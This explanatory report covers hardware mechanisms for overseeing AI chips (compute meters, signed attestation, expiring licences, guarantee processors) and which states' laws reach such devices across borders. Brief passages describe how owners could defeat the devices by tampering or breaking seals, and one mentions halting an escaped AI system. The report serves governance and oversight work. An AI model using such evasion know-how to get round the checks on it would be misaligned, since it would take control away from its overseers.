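# Hardware-enforced oversight of AI systems across national borders: jurisdiction, legal requirements and recognition

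## What is a hardware oversight device, and who is involved when AI runs across borders?

A hardware oversight device is a physical component in or beside AI computers that measures, reports or limits their use and is designed to resist tampering. The computers run on AI chips, which are processors for training or running AI models. Companies usually install these chips by the thousand in data centres. Most oversight devices are still proposals, or new uses for security features that chip companies added for commercial reasons.

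Some everyday products already use similar mechanisms. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone, whose security module blocks unauthorised applications, and Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. It also cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency design with a back door that let officials read private data.

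Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for attaching oversight to chips: large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, suppliers can withhold chips, and engineers can count the operations that chips perform. Training data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them. The supply chain is also very narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and Nvidia in the United States designs most of them, so a requirement that one or two governments impose at the source can end up in machines all over the world, including in countries that had no part in writing it.

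A device can measure, report and intervene, and these functions carry different legal weight. A measurement that never leaves the machine affects hardly anyone. A report that leaves the building transfers information, perhaps trade secrets, and perhaps to a foreign government. Slowing or stopping a chip interferes with somebody's property and affects everyone who depends on it. This ordering is an inference from general rules about data and property, not a statutory classification.

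### Measuring: a counter of computation

The simplest device is a meter. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list what it could measure: multiplications, bytes moved to memory, energy, or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor). Clock cycles are a good candidate because they are easy to track, relatively hard to falsify and roughly proportional to the arithmetic done. A circuit adds one to a running total at every tick. Multiplying that total by the most operations the chip can perform per tick gives an upper limit on the computation it has carried out.

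One chip's total means little by itself. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. A chip performing 10¹⁵ of these a second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold alone, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would take less than twelve days. So somebody has to add up the counts from every chip in the training run and be sure that the developer has not left any out.

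Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) can access them.

### Reporting: signed attestation

A measurement is useful to outsiders only if they have a reason to believe it. Attestation can provide that reason. It is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software or activity, which outsiders can check. O'Gara and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows.

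1. The device generates two mathematically linked keys. The private key stays in a protected module on the device, and the outsider receives the public key before any measuring starts.
2. The device collects its measurements, ideally inside a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the processor that even the machine's operator cannot inspect or alter.
3. The device uses the private key to compute a signature over the measurements, and sends both.
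4. The outsider checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed a digit on the way, the check fails.

This part already exists. Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture. At start-up, the chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and it can then issue attestation reports. Cloud companies sell this sort of protection to customers who share machines with other customers they don't know.

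A valid signature proves where a number came from. It doesn't prove that the meter was accurate, and it cannot cover anything that no meter recorded. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, states that "attestation can only witness metered quantities". These include operations and running time, but people have to decide separately whether a model harmed someone. Location is an intermediate case, since timing a signed exchange between the chip and servers in known places puts an upper limit on how far the chip can be from them.

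### Intervening: the expiring licence

An expiring licence is a small digital file containing a signed permission, which a chip must read to keep working at full speed and which its operator has to renew. The literature calls this scheme "offline licensing". The file is unrelated to the export licence that a government may grant for selling the chip.

In O'Gara and colleagues' design, the chip maker stores the licence issuer's public key and a number unique to that chip in memory that nobody can rewrite. The issuer then signs a licence file that specifies the chip, the licence's place in the sequence, and how much work it permits. When the operator loads the file, the chip checks the signature to rule out forgeries, the chip number to prevent one licence from being used on several chips, and the sequence number to prevent the operator from reloading an old licence. A meter then counts down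 the permitted work. When it reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops until the operator loads a new licence.

Designers can choose how much a chip slows when its licence expires. Ansari reports that RAND, a US research organisation, proposed reducing it to 1% of its normal performance. A job that took a day would then take more than three months, though the chip would still respond to its operator. Ansari notes that this resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme in which customers pay to unlock features of processors they already have. A more drastic design spreads thousands of tiny blocks across the chip. Each block checks licences independently and disables a piece of essential circuitry when the allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use fewer than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or less than 0.5%.

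The scheme is "offline" because the chip can check a licence without a network connection. This matters legally because the issuer, possibly on another continent, can shut the chip off by declining to sign the next licence file, without sending a command. Operators know in advance when a licence will expire, and CNAS counts this predictability as an advantage. It is less reassuring if the issuer is a foreign government whose relations with the operator's country have recently soured.

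### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called FlexHEG that can perform all three functions. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. Each AI chip, or a small group of them, would sit inside a sealed enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor called the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor.

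Suppose a developer has promised to keep a training run below some amount of computation. The guarantee processors on all the chips involved would count operations, exchange authenticated messages and add up their counts. They could then issue a signed claim that the total stayed under the limit, without disclosing the total or anything about the model. Besides measuring and reporting, the processors could optionally intervene. The firmware would then also contain rules, and the processors would block whatever broke them. The power to set those rules could belong to the chip's owner alone, to a group of states voting together, or to somebody in between.

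If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and may destroy the chip. The designers kept that circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor could still give someone remote control, however, if it required a firmware update every three months, say, and blocked the chip when none arrived. Whoever signs the updates would then control something very close to an expiring licence. To avoid this, an earlier version of the proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), suggested that owners could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a cap on how many chips may work together. That version also ruled out any reporting to outsiders without the owner's permission.

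### Seals, inspections and how ready everything is

Much of this can be done with simpler methods. An inspector can visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with a list and put numbered seals on the cabinets. If a seal is broken on the next visit, somebody has opened the cabinet. Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that, for their enclosure too, visible evidence of tampering is enough when the aim is to check what chips did in the past. A promise about future use needs stronger protection, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught can break the seal and keep using the chips.

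US legislators have treated inspection as a substitute for electronic safeguards. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a chip security mechanism. Rehman objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can prepare for it. CNAS describes a similar reported case, in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

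Ansari's paper, from April 2026, is the most systematic assessment of readiness. It sorts 20 mechanisms onto a four-point scale: currently deployable (a working prototype or product exists), near-term (engineering remains, but no basic research), requires R&D (plausible, with no working prototype) and speculative. Several of the 20 are not devices at all. Cloud billing records and export controls are on the list too. The ratings that concern devices and their physical substitutes look like this:

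| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable |
| Metering a building's electricity | Currently deployable for spotting large computing sites; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Attestation using existing commercial chips | Near-term |
| Attestation that would withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Tamper-resistant counter of computation on the chip | Requires R&D |
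| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licence enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Several parties jointly approving a training run by cryptographic key | Speculative |

The oversight methods ready today rely mostly on people and paperwork. The electronics that would let one state trust another's data centres without sending anyone inside are not ready yet. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the guarantee processor into leading chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their importance for the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. Adding parts to existing chips or changing their firmware would be quicker, but new firmware would generally require the chip companies' cooperation because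 the chips accept only firmware signed by their makers.

Ratings like these age quickly, and Ansari drew them from published literature, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Some hardware existed before then. The 2024 FlexHEG report mentions a proof of concept that cost under $5,000 a unit and that its builders did not intend to be fully secure. Newer developments are commercial. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). In September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) published the Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design for continuously monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) with software and hardware.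 *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (Uko, 2026) reports that the platform can quarantine an agent within milliseconds and involves more than 100 industry partners.

A chip company now offers a design in which hardware helps to intervene, which is more progress than a reader of the April table would expect. But the design's stated purpose is to help a company secure agents, and a company that wants to contain its own agents has no reason to sabotage the equipment. A government overseeing a reluctant foreign data centre can't assume the same of the operator. Anyone with physical possession of a chip and enough money can probably defeat any of these devices, so Ansari proposes that tampering should cost more than compliance and leave traces that inspectors can find.

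### An example deployment

Suppose a US company designs AI chips and a Taiwanese company makes them. A Singaporean operator installs them in a data centre in Malaysia and rents them to a French developer, whose model serves users in the EU and Brazil. This is an ordinary commercial arrangement. Suppose the chips also carry a device that counts computation, issues signed reports and enforces an expiring licence.

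| Party | Where | Connection to the device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designer | United States | Designs the device and signs its firmware |
| Manufacturer | Taiwan | Builds the chip and can place keys in it |
| Operator | Company in Singapore, machines in Malaysia | Has physical possession; loads the licences |
| Developer | France | Runs the work that the device measures; loses it if the chips stop |
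| Users | EU and Brazil | Rely on the model; their data passes through the chips |
| Key holder | Open | Can verify reports or authorise actions |
| Host state | Malaysia | Governs the territory where the device sits |

The key holder is the company, state or body whose cryptographic keys let it verify the device's reports or authorise its actions. The example leaves the key holder's identity open because so much depends on it. The US designer is the obvious candidate, but a Malaysian regulator or an international body could hold the keys instead, or one body could hold the keys for reading and another the keys for licensing. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, call whoever has technical control of a shutdown mechanism the "intervention owner", and warn that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. In the example, a US designer with the licence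 keys could stop a French company's service in Brazil without owning any of the chips in Malaysia.

Even within one country, a party can have technical control over an AI system without legal authority over it, or the reverse. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, asked whether US officials could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. One obstacle was physical, since on-site backup power had kept data centres running in two recent events when their grid connection failed. The other was uncertainty over who had the authority to order what, which grows when five or six more legal systems are involved.

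International lawyers handle it by dividing a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three parts.

Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules for persons, things or conduct. A state needs some genuine connection to what it regulates, and several states can have one. The United States could forbid the designer to export chips without the device, Malaysia could require the operator to admit inspectors, and the EU could require the developer to keep records of its training runs. All of these rules might apply to the same machines at the same time, and they might conflict.

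Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority of a state's courts to hear a dispute and bind the parties. Suppose a licence lapses through a clerical error and the French developer loses a month of computing. It might sue the operator or the designer in France, Singapore or the United States, depending on the contracts and each country's rules. If it won against the operator in Paris but the operator's money were in Singapore, a Singaporean court would normally have to recognise the judgment before the developer could collect.

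Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance by official acts, such as searching a building or seizing equipment. A state normally has it only on its own territory, unless another state consents. For example, US officials may fine the designer in the United States for breaking a US rule about chips in Malaysia, but they need Malaysia's consent to enter the Malaysian data centre and remove the chips.

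Disabling a machine in another country used to require someone to be there, so it was fairly easy to tell when enforcement had crossed a border. With an expiring licence, an official in Washington could tell the chip designer in California not to sign the next file, and some days later the chips in Malaysia would drop to 1% of their speed. Without anyone entering Malaysia, this would have much the same effect as unplugging the chips there.

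Any device of this kind therefore needs rules on who may command it and who must accept it. Commanding it means reading its records, changing its rules or letting its licence run out. The rules on acceptance must settle whether Malaysia has to allow the device into its data centres, and whether a regulator in Brussels or Brasília has to believe the device's reports.

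## Which countries' laws reach the device?

Five legal links can connect a state to the device or to someone involved with it: the territory where the chips are, the nationality of the company that runs them or holds the keys, the origin of the technology, the market that the AI model serves, and contract. Territory and nationality are the least controversial. No general rule of international law ranks these links, so when two states both have good claims, neither can normally make the other give way.

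### Territory, nationality and contract

Malaysia can make rules for any data centre on its territory, whoever owns it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the territorial principle also covers conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects inside the state. This extension causes more trouble, because a shutdown ordered in California has effects in Malaysia, and a model running in Malaysia has effects in Brazil.

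A state can regulate its own citizens and companies abroad on the basis of their nationality. Singapore can tell the operator how to run its Malaysian site, and the United States can tell the chip designer what to do with its keys. But if the operator runs the site through a company incorporated in Malaysia, that company is normally Malaysian in law, and Singapore would have to give its orders to the parent.

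The nationality of whoever stores the device's reports can matter more than where the reports are stored. *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter essay, illustrates this with the experience of European cloud customers. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US law enforcement compel American companies to produce data they hold abroad, and in June 2025 Microsoft France told a French Senate hearing under oath that it could not guarantee that data stored in France was safe from US authorities. Congress wrote the Act for communications and cloud providers, so it may not cover a chip designer that only collects meter readings, but a US court has other ways to demand documents from a US company.

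Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often an operator's nationality gives a foreign government a jurisdictional link to a data centre. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US shares were 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% by value, which the researchers think is an underestimate. These figures are rough because the team used investment as a proxy for computing power and could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which accounted for 36% of the value.

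Parties to a contract can create the link to a country's law themselves. The designer's terms of sale could require the operator to leave the device in place, load licences only from a named issuer, and take any dispute to a Californian court. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. If the operator sells the chips to someone who never accepted those terms, the designer can sue the operator but will usually have no contractual claim against the buyer. The parties also cannot contract out of Malaysian criminal law. Even if they choose Californian law, a court in the EU may apply certain mandatory rules that protect a state's essential public interests.

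### How US export rules follow a chip

The United States makes unusually broad use of a technology's origin to claim jurisdiction. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Part 734* applies them to all US-origin items "wherever located", with some exclusions such as published information. Not every sale of an item subject to the EAR needs an export licence. Other parts of the regulations specify which items, destinations, users and uses require one.

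The chips in the example come from a Taiwanese factory, so they may not count as US-origin. BIS has jurisdiction over them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign goods made with US technology. For advanced chips, the test is roughly as follows.

1. The item must be on BIS's list of advanced chips and the computers containing them.
2. It must be the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or come from a plant where some essential equipment is the direct product of specified US technology or software. Testing equipment counts.
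3. The seller must know that the item is going to a covered destination. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, that came to mean anywhere in the world, so this step excludes almost nothing.

A US-designed chip made in a Taiwanese factory that relies on US equipment would almost certainly meet this test. Under a separate rule, BIS generally also covers foreign products if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of their value, or more than 10% for a few destinations. For some products, any amount is enough. A European company that built its own oversight device around a US security chip would have to calculate that share, and BIS sets extra conditions for encryption components.

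Once a chip is subject to the EAR, later events can also require permission. A shipment from one foreign country to another is a re-export, so shipping the chip from Taiwan to Malaysia counts even though it has never been in the United States. A change of end user or end use within one country is an in-country transfer, which could include the operator selling its chips to a neighboring company or putting them to a different use without moving them.

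These definitions recently became much more important for the example. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a BIS rule has required export licences since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips going to or within Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand. Qualifying transactions with US-headquartered recipients are exempt, but the example's operator is Singaporean. The same rule rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its separate export classification for AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but kept the worldwide reach of the direct product rule for chips.

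The November rule also covers how data centres use their chips. A supplier anywhere in the world needs an export licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold.

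The French developer is not a customer of this kind. But if the operator later rented enough capacity to a Chinese company, that change of use could itself require an export licence, even if the operator had not been party to the original sale. Operators of data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat works without anyone entering a foreign building, because the operators will want more chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

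The provision most relevant to expiring licences dates from December 2024. It applies the same BIS export controls to software keys that renew a hardware use licence as to the hardware. An authorisation to export the hardware also covers its keys. If the hardware needed no authorisation when it was first exported but a requirement came later, the new requirement applies to subsequent keys. On a plain reading, someone who installed chips in Malaysia before November 2026, when those chips needed no export authorisation, might now need US permission for each renewal file.

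BIS wrote this provision for commercial software keys, so applying it to an oversight device is an inference. It also exempts keys that "unlock dormant functionality". A file that restores a slowed chip to full speed could arguably fit that description, although it seems more natural to read the file as renewing a permission the operator already had. If a Malaysian regulator generated its own keys and signed the files in Kuala Lumpur, the provision would settle how to classify those files, but not whether files made entirely outside the United States are subject to the EAR at all.

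All of this assumes BIS can find out where chips are and who is using them. Ansari points out that export controls rely on checking end use and detecting diversion after a sale, but provide no means of doing either. An oversight device could supply some of that information. Even if US law reaches a chip, it may not currently require such a device.

### How the EU AI Act reaches companies outside the EU

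The EU's AI Act starts from the market. Article 2 covers several groups, of which three matter most here:

- providers, the companies that develop AI systems or general-purpose models and put them on the EU market, wherever those companies are established;
- deployers, the organisations that use AI systems professionally, if they are established or located in the EU;
- providers and deployers of AI systems outside the EU, if people use the system's output in the EU.

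The last group extends the Act furthest. If a Brazilian company runs a CV-screening system in São Paulo and sends the rankings to an employer in Lisbon, the Act can apply even if the company has never sold the system in Europe, because the employer uses its output there. This provision covers AI systems, not general-purpose models on their own. A non-EU company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must usually appoint an authorised representative in the EU whom regulators can contact, though some open-source models are exempt.

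The French developer comes under the Act wherever it rents its chips. The Act does not automatically cover the US designer or the Singaporean operator, because supplying chips or computing power does not by itself make a company a provider or deployer of an AI system. If EU regulators wanted the device's records, they would ordinarily ask the developer, which would need a contractual right to get them from the operator or the key holder.

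Article 2 also excludes from the Act systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. The second exclusion may limit the Act's reach over a computation meter, which is most useful during training. But the Act's duties for finished models can still depend on how much computation went into them.

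Brazil's general data protection law creates a similar link. It applies when a company processes personal data to offer goods or services to people in Brazil, wherever the company or its servers are. This would let Brazil regulate how the French developer handles Brazilian users' data, but it gives Brazil no obvious authority over the Malaysian chips.

### Who controls computing power in practice?

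Governments have been trying to reduce these foreign claims by building data centres at home, often in the name of "compute sovereignty". *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three meanings of the phrase: how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip suppliers.

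They examined nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. Three were American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the main counts. The providers had 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large, interconnected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips, spread over 33 countries:

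| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Countries with hardware suitable for training AI | 24 |
| Countries with hardware suitable only for running it | 9 |
| AI-equipped regions in the United States | 26 |
| AI-equipped regions in China | 22 |
| AI-equipped regions in the EU | 27 |

Brazil was the only South American country in the group and South Africa the only African one. When the researchers required both local territory and a domestically owned provider, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified. Only the United States and China have domestic chip suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic that draws on the Oxford research and puts the American share of AI chips above 95%.

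The study counts regions of very different sizes equally and leaves out private clusters and small local clouds. A country could therefore have more computing power under domestic control than its figures show. Still, the three levels correspond quite closely to three of the legal links. A government that builds a data centre at home gains the territorial link. If it also uses a local operator, it removes a foreign state's claim based on the operator's nationality, but its chips are still subject to US export rules.

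CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) finds the same dependence in government-backed projects. Of the 185 it tracked, more than three-fifths disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved a US company. Nvidia supplied chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that some governments now want full operational control of cloud services, and sometimes majority local ownership, as well as local buildings. Meeting those demands would change who receives orders about the device, but not where the chip comes from.

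### Data embassies and other ways to move authority

A host state can also agree to give up some of its territorial authority. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty for a "data embassy", a space in a Luxembourg data centre where Estonia keeps copies of important government databases. Luxembourg agreed to treat the premises as inviolable, so its officials cannot search them or seize equipment without Estonia's consent. This protection borrows from diplomatic law but depends on the treaty, because the space is not an ordinary embassy. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

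A 2018 Bahraini law allows foreign cloud customers' content to remain under the law of their home state while it is stored in a Bahraini data centre. The building and machines remain under Bahraini law.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law combines both ideas. The kingdom's communications regulator published it for consultation in April 2025, with three models:

| Type of hub | Who uses or runs it | Whose law would apply |
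| --- | --- | --- |
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | The foreign state's, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia |
| Extended | An approved operator serving customers | The foreign state's, under agreements with Saudi Arabia |
| Virtual | A service provider in Saudi Arabia | A designated foreign state's, for customers' content |

Saudi Arabia's proposed arrangements are in a consultation draft, which gives nobody legal rights. A company could rely on them only after Saudi Arabia enacts them and concludes the necessary agreements. Estonia's data embassy and Bahrain's law are already in effect.

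The wording of such an agreement would matter for an oversight device. An agreement about "customer content" might not cover the device's own log, which records the customer's activity but belongs to someone else. An agreement about premises would cover the log and the chip while they stayed inside. Neither agreement would exempt the chip from US export rules, because those rules don't depend on whose territory it is in. If Malaysia gave France a data embassy, bringing in the hardware could still require a US export licence.

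### The example deployment, state by state

The table applies these links to the example and shows whom each state could plausibly make rules for. Each state could compel only some of them to comply. No court has ruled on a deployment like this one.

| State | Legal link | Whom it can order | What the order concerns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Origin of the technology; designer's nationality | The designer directly; the manufacturer, operator and later buyers through export rules | The chip and probably its renewal files; records the designer holds |
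| Taiwan | Territory where the factory stands; manufacturer's nationality | The manufacturer | The chip, mainly before it leaves Taiwan |
| Malaysia | Territory where the chips and device stand | The operator and anyone working at the site | The chip, and data stored there |
| Singapore | Operator's nationality | The operator and its management | The chip through the operator; the operator's records |
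| France | Developer's nationality and place of business | The developer | The model and the developer's data |
| EU | Developer's establishment; market served | The developer | The model and users' personal data |
| Brazil | Market served | The developer, as a supplier to people in Brazil | Users' personal data and the service offered to them |

The key holder could add another country to the table. If a Swiss foundation held the licence keys, Switzerland would gain authority over a body able to slow the chips, despite having no other connection with the deployment. If the US designer held them, the US, which has the broadest claim over the hardware, would also have direct authority over the company that keeps it running. Contracts could send the parties' disputes to courts in any of these countries or to private arbitration elsewhere.

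### When two states give incompatible orders

Overlapping laws don't necessarily conflict. If the United States requires the chip to report its location and the EU requires the developer to keep training records, the companies can comply with both. The US Supreme Court took a narrow view of conflict in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), a competition case about London reinsurers. It found no true conflict because the reinsurers could comply with both British and US law, even though British law permitted what US law prohibited.

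A true conflict could easily arise over an expiring licence. Suppose BIS suspends the export authorisation for the Malaysian chips, so that the designer may no longer send renewal files. The operator has paid for a year of renewals, and a Malaysian court orders the designer to keep supplying them. The designer can't obey both the suspension and the court order. BIS states that complying with the EAR does not excuse anyone from complying with foreign law, or vice versa.

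Demands for data can produce the same problem. A US authority might order the designer to hand over logs kept by its French subsidiary. If the logs identified individual users, EU data protection law could prevent the subsidiary from releasing them based on the US order alone. Keeping personal data out of the logs would avoid this conflict, which is a good reason for the device to record only totals.

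The hardware dispute has a precedent. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended a ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign firms using US technology under licence. France ordered Dresser France, a US-owned company, to deliver its compressors anyway, and the US government responded by cutting the company off from US goods and technology. A Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, also US-owned, to honour its delivery contract despite the ban. The United States lifted the measures that November.

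France could get its way in the short term in 1982 because the compressors were in France and worked without further American help. Malaysia would be in a weaker position with chips that need a fresh signature every few weeks. The US order would take effect as soon as the designer stopped signing, but a Malaysian order to continue would have no effect until someone with the key obeyed it.

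## May one country read or switch off a device in another?

Foreign officials clearly need a host state's consent to enter a data centre. It is much less clear whether they need it to get the same result from home, by reading a device's reports or stopping a chip remotely. No international court has decided this question, so lawyers have to reason from older rules, the oldest of which comes from a case about a shipping accident.

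### The Lotus rule

On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus hit a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France objected that Turkey had no authority to try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The court ruled for Turkey in 1927.

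The Court held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. It also held that a state acting on its own territory is largely free to apply its laws to events abroad, unless a rule forbids it. Turkey could therefore try Demons after arresting him in Turkey, but it could not have sent police to Marseille to arrest him.

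The judges added that an offence can count as committed where its effects occur, so being on a French ship did not protect Demons from prosecution. By the same reasoning, Malaysia could prosecute someone who sent a shutdown command from California to a device in Malaysia and later arrived in Kuala Lumpur.

Serdy (2026), in an essay for the University of Southampton, writes of the judgment's "near-universal disapproval", and states have since reversed its result for ship collisions by treaty. But the ban on enforcement abroad has survived. Japan relied on it in a 2021 statement about cyber operations, one of 24 national positions quoted in *Sovereignty*, a reference page from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre.

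The ban also appears in the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a non-binding study that gives a group of experts' views on how international law applies to cyber operations. *Data Extraterritoriality*, a law review article, quotes the Manual as permitting enforcement abroad only under "a specific allocation of authority under international law" or with "valid consent by a foreign government". The consent has to come from the government, so an operator's signature on a supply contract is not enough.

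Suppose that the US designer is the key holder in the example deployment. The United States could then involve itself with the Malaysian chips in four increasingly intrusive ways:

| Case | Who acts | Where the effect falls | Has Malaysia consented? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The device reports under contract | The operator lets the device send reports; the designer receives them | Information leaves Malaysia; the chips keep working | No, though the operator has |
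| A US order to hand over reports stored abroad | A US court or agency orders the designer, whose staff retrieve the files | A copy leaves Malaysia; the chips keep working | No |
| The licence lapses | A US official forbids renewal; the designer does nothing | The chips in Malaysia slow down or stop | Arguably, if it admitted the chips knowing they needed renewals |
| A shutdown command | A US official, or the designer on that official's instructions, sends it | The chips in Malaysia stop | No |

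### Reading a device that reports under contract

Contractual reporting is the easiest case to defend because the operator agreed to it, a private company receives the reports, and no foreign official has acted in Malaysia.

The position could change if the US government required designers to collect the reports and forward them, because the arrangement would then look more like a permanent inspection. New Zealand considers that sovereignty prohibits official investigations on foreign territory, and Brazil regards intercepting another state's telecommunications as a violation of sovereignty. But Canada does not think that cyber espionage breaches sovereignty, and the United States maintains that international law contains no general ban on collecting intelligence abroad. A report that an operator has knowingly agreed to send is less intrusive than either interception or espionage, so a host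 state would have trouble objecting on sovereignty grounds alone and would do better to rely on its data protection and secrecy laws.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime does let a private person's consent replace a government's. Article 32 allows authorities in one member country to receive stored data from another if they have the "lawful and voluntary consent" of whoever may lawfully disclose it. Eurojust's *Trans-border access to stored computer data under Article 32* (2024) notes that the article applies to specific criminal investigations and proceedings. It therefore would not cover a device that reports every week even when nobody suspects a crime. An operator's consent also may not be fully voluntary if its chips stop working when it refuses.

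### Ordering a company to fetch data from abroad

States more often get data stored abroad by ordering a company within their own borders to produce it. The best-known dispute began in December 2013, when a US court issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer under investigation for drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over account information stored in the United States but refused to produce the emails because they were on a server in Dublin.

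The two sides disagreed about where the search would take place. The government argued that Microsoft's staff could retrieve and disclose the emails from within the United States, so nothing official would happen in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the seizure would happen where the emails were. A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016, reasoning that Congress had not intended the 1986 statute authorizing the warrant to apply abroad. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act the following month and made the case moot.

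The Act made the location of data irrelevant if a provider has "possession, custody, or control" of it. It also gives the provider a special right to object if the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". To qualify, a government needs an agreement with the United States under the Act. The UK and Australia were the first to sign one. If the conflict is with any other country's law, the provider can still ask the judge to weigh that country's interests, but the judge might not find them more important.

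Other countries have adopted similar methods. Belgium's highest court held, in a case about Skype, that ordering a company to produce data stored abroad does not mean Belgian officials are acting abroad, because the order only requires the company to cooperate. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order certain service providers in another to produce electronic evidence, wherever it is stored. Norway's Supreme Court went further in 2019, in a case about the music service Tidal. It approved a search in which Norwegian investigators at the company's Oslo premises downloaded source code from a server in the United States, because they used the company's own login details and the search concerned a Norwegian company.

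Critics object that all this bypasses the state where the data is, even though treaties on legal assistance between governments exist for such requests. That objection has become less persuasive, at least among Western countries, partly because cloud companies move data so freely that its location can be accidental. That reasoning is weaker for an oversight device, because its chips are in a known building in Malaysia and its reports may be valuable because they describe what happens there.

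In practice, access to a device's reports depends largely on who controls them. If copies go to the designer's servers, a US court can order the designer to produce them. If the only copy is on a machine in Malaysia that the designer cannot access, the same order achieves very little, and US officials would need Malaysia's help or leverage over the operator. A designer that wants to avoid such disputes can arrange never to receive the reports.

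### Letting a licence lapse

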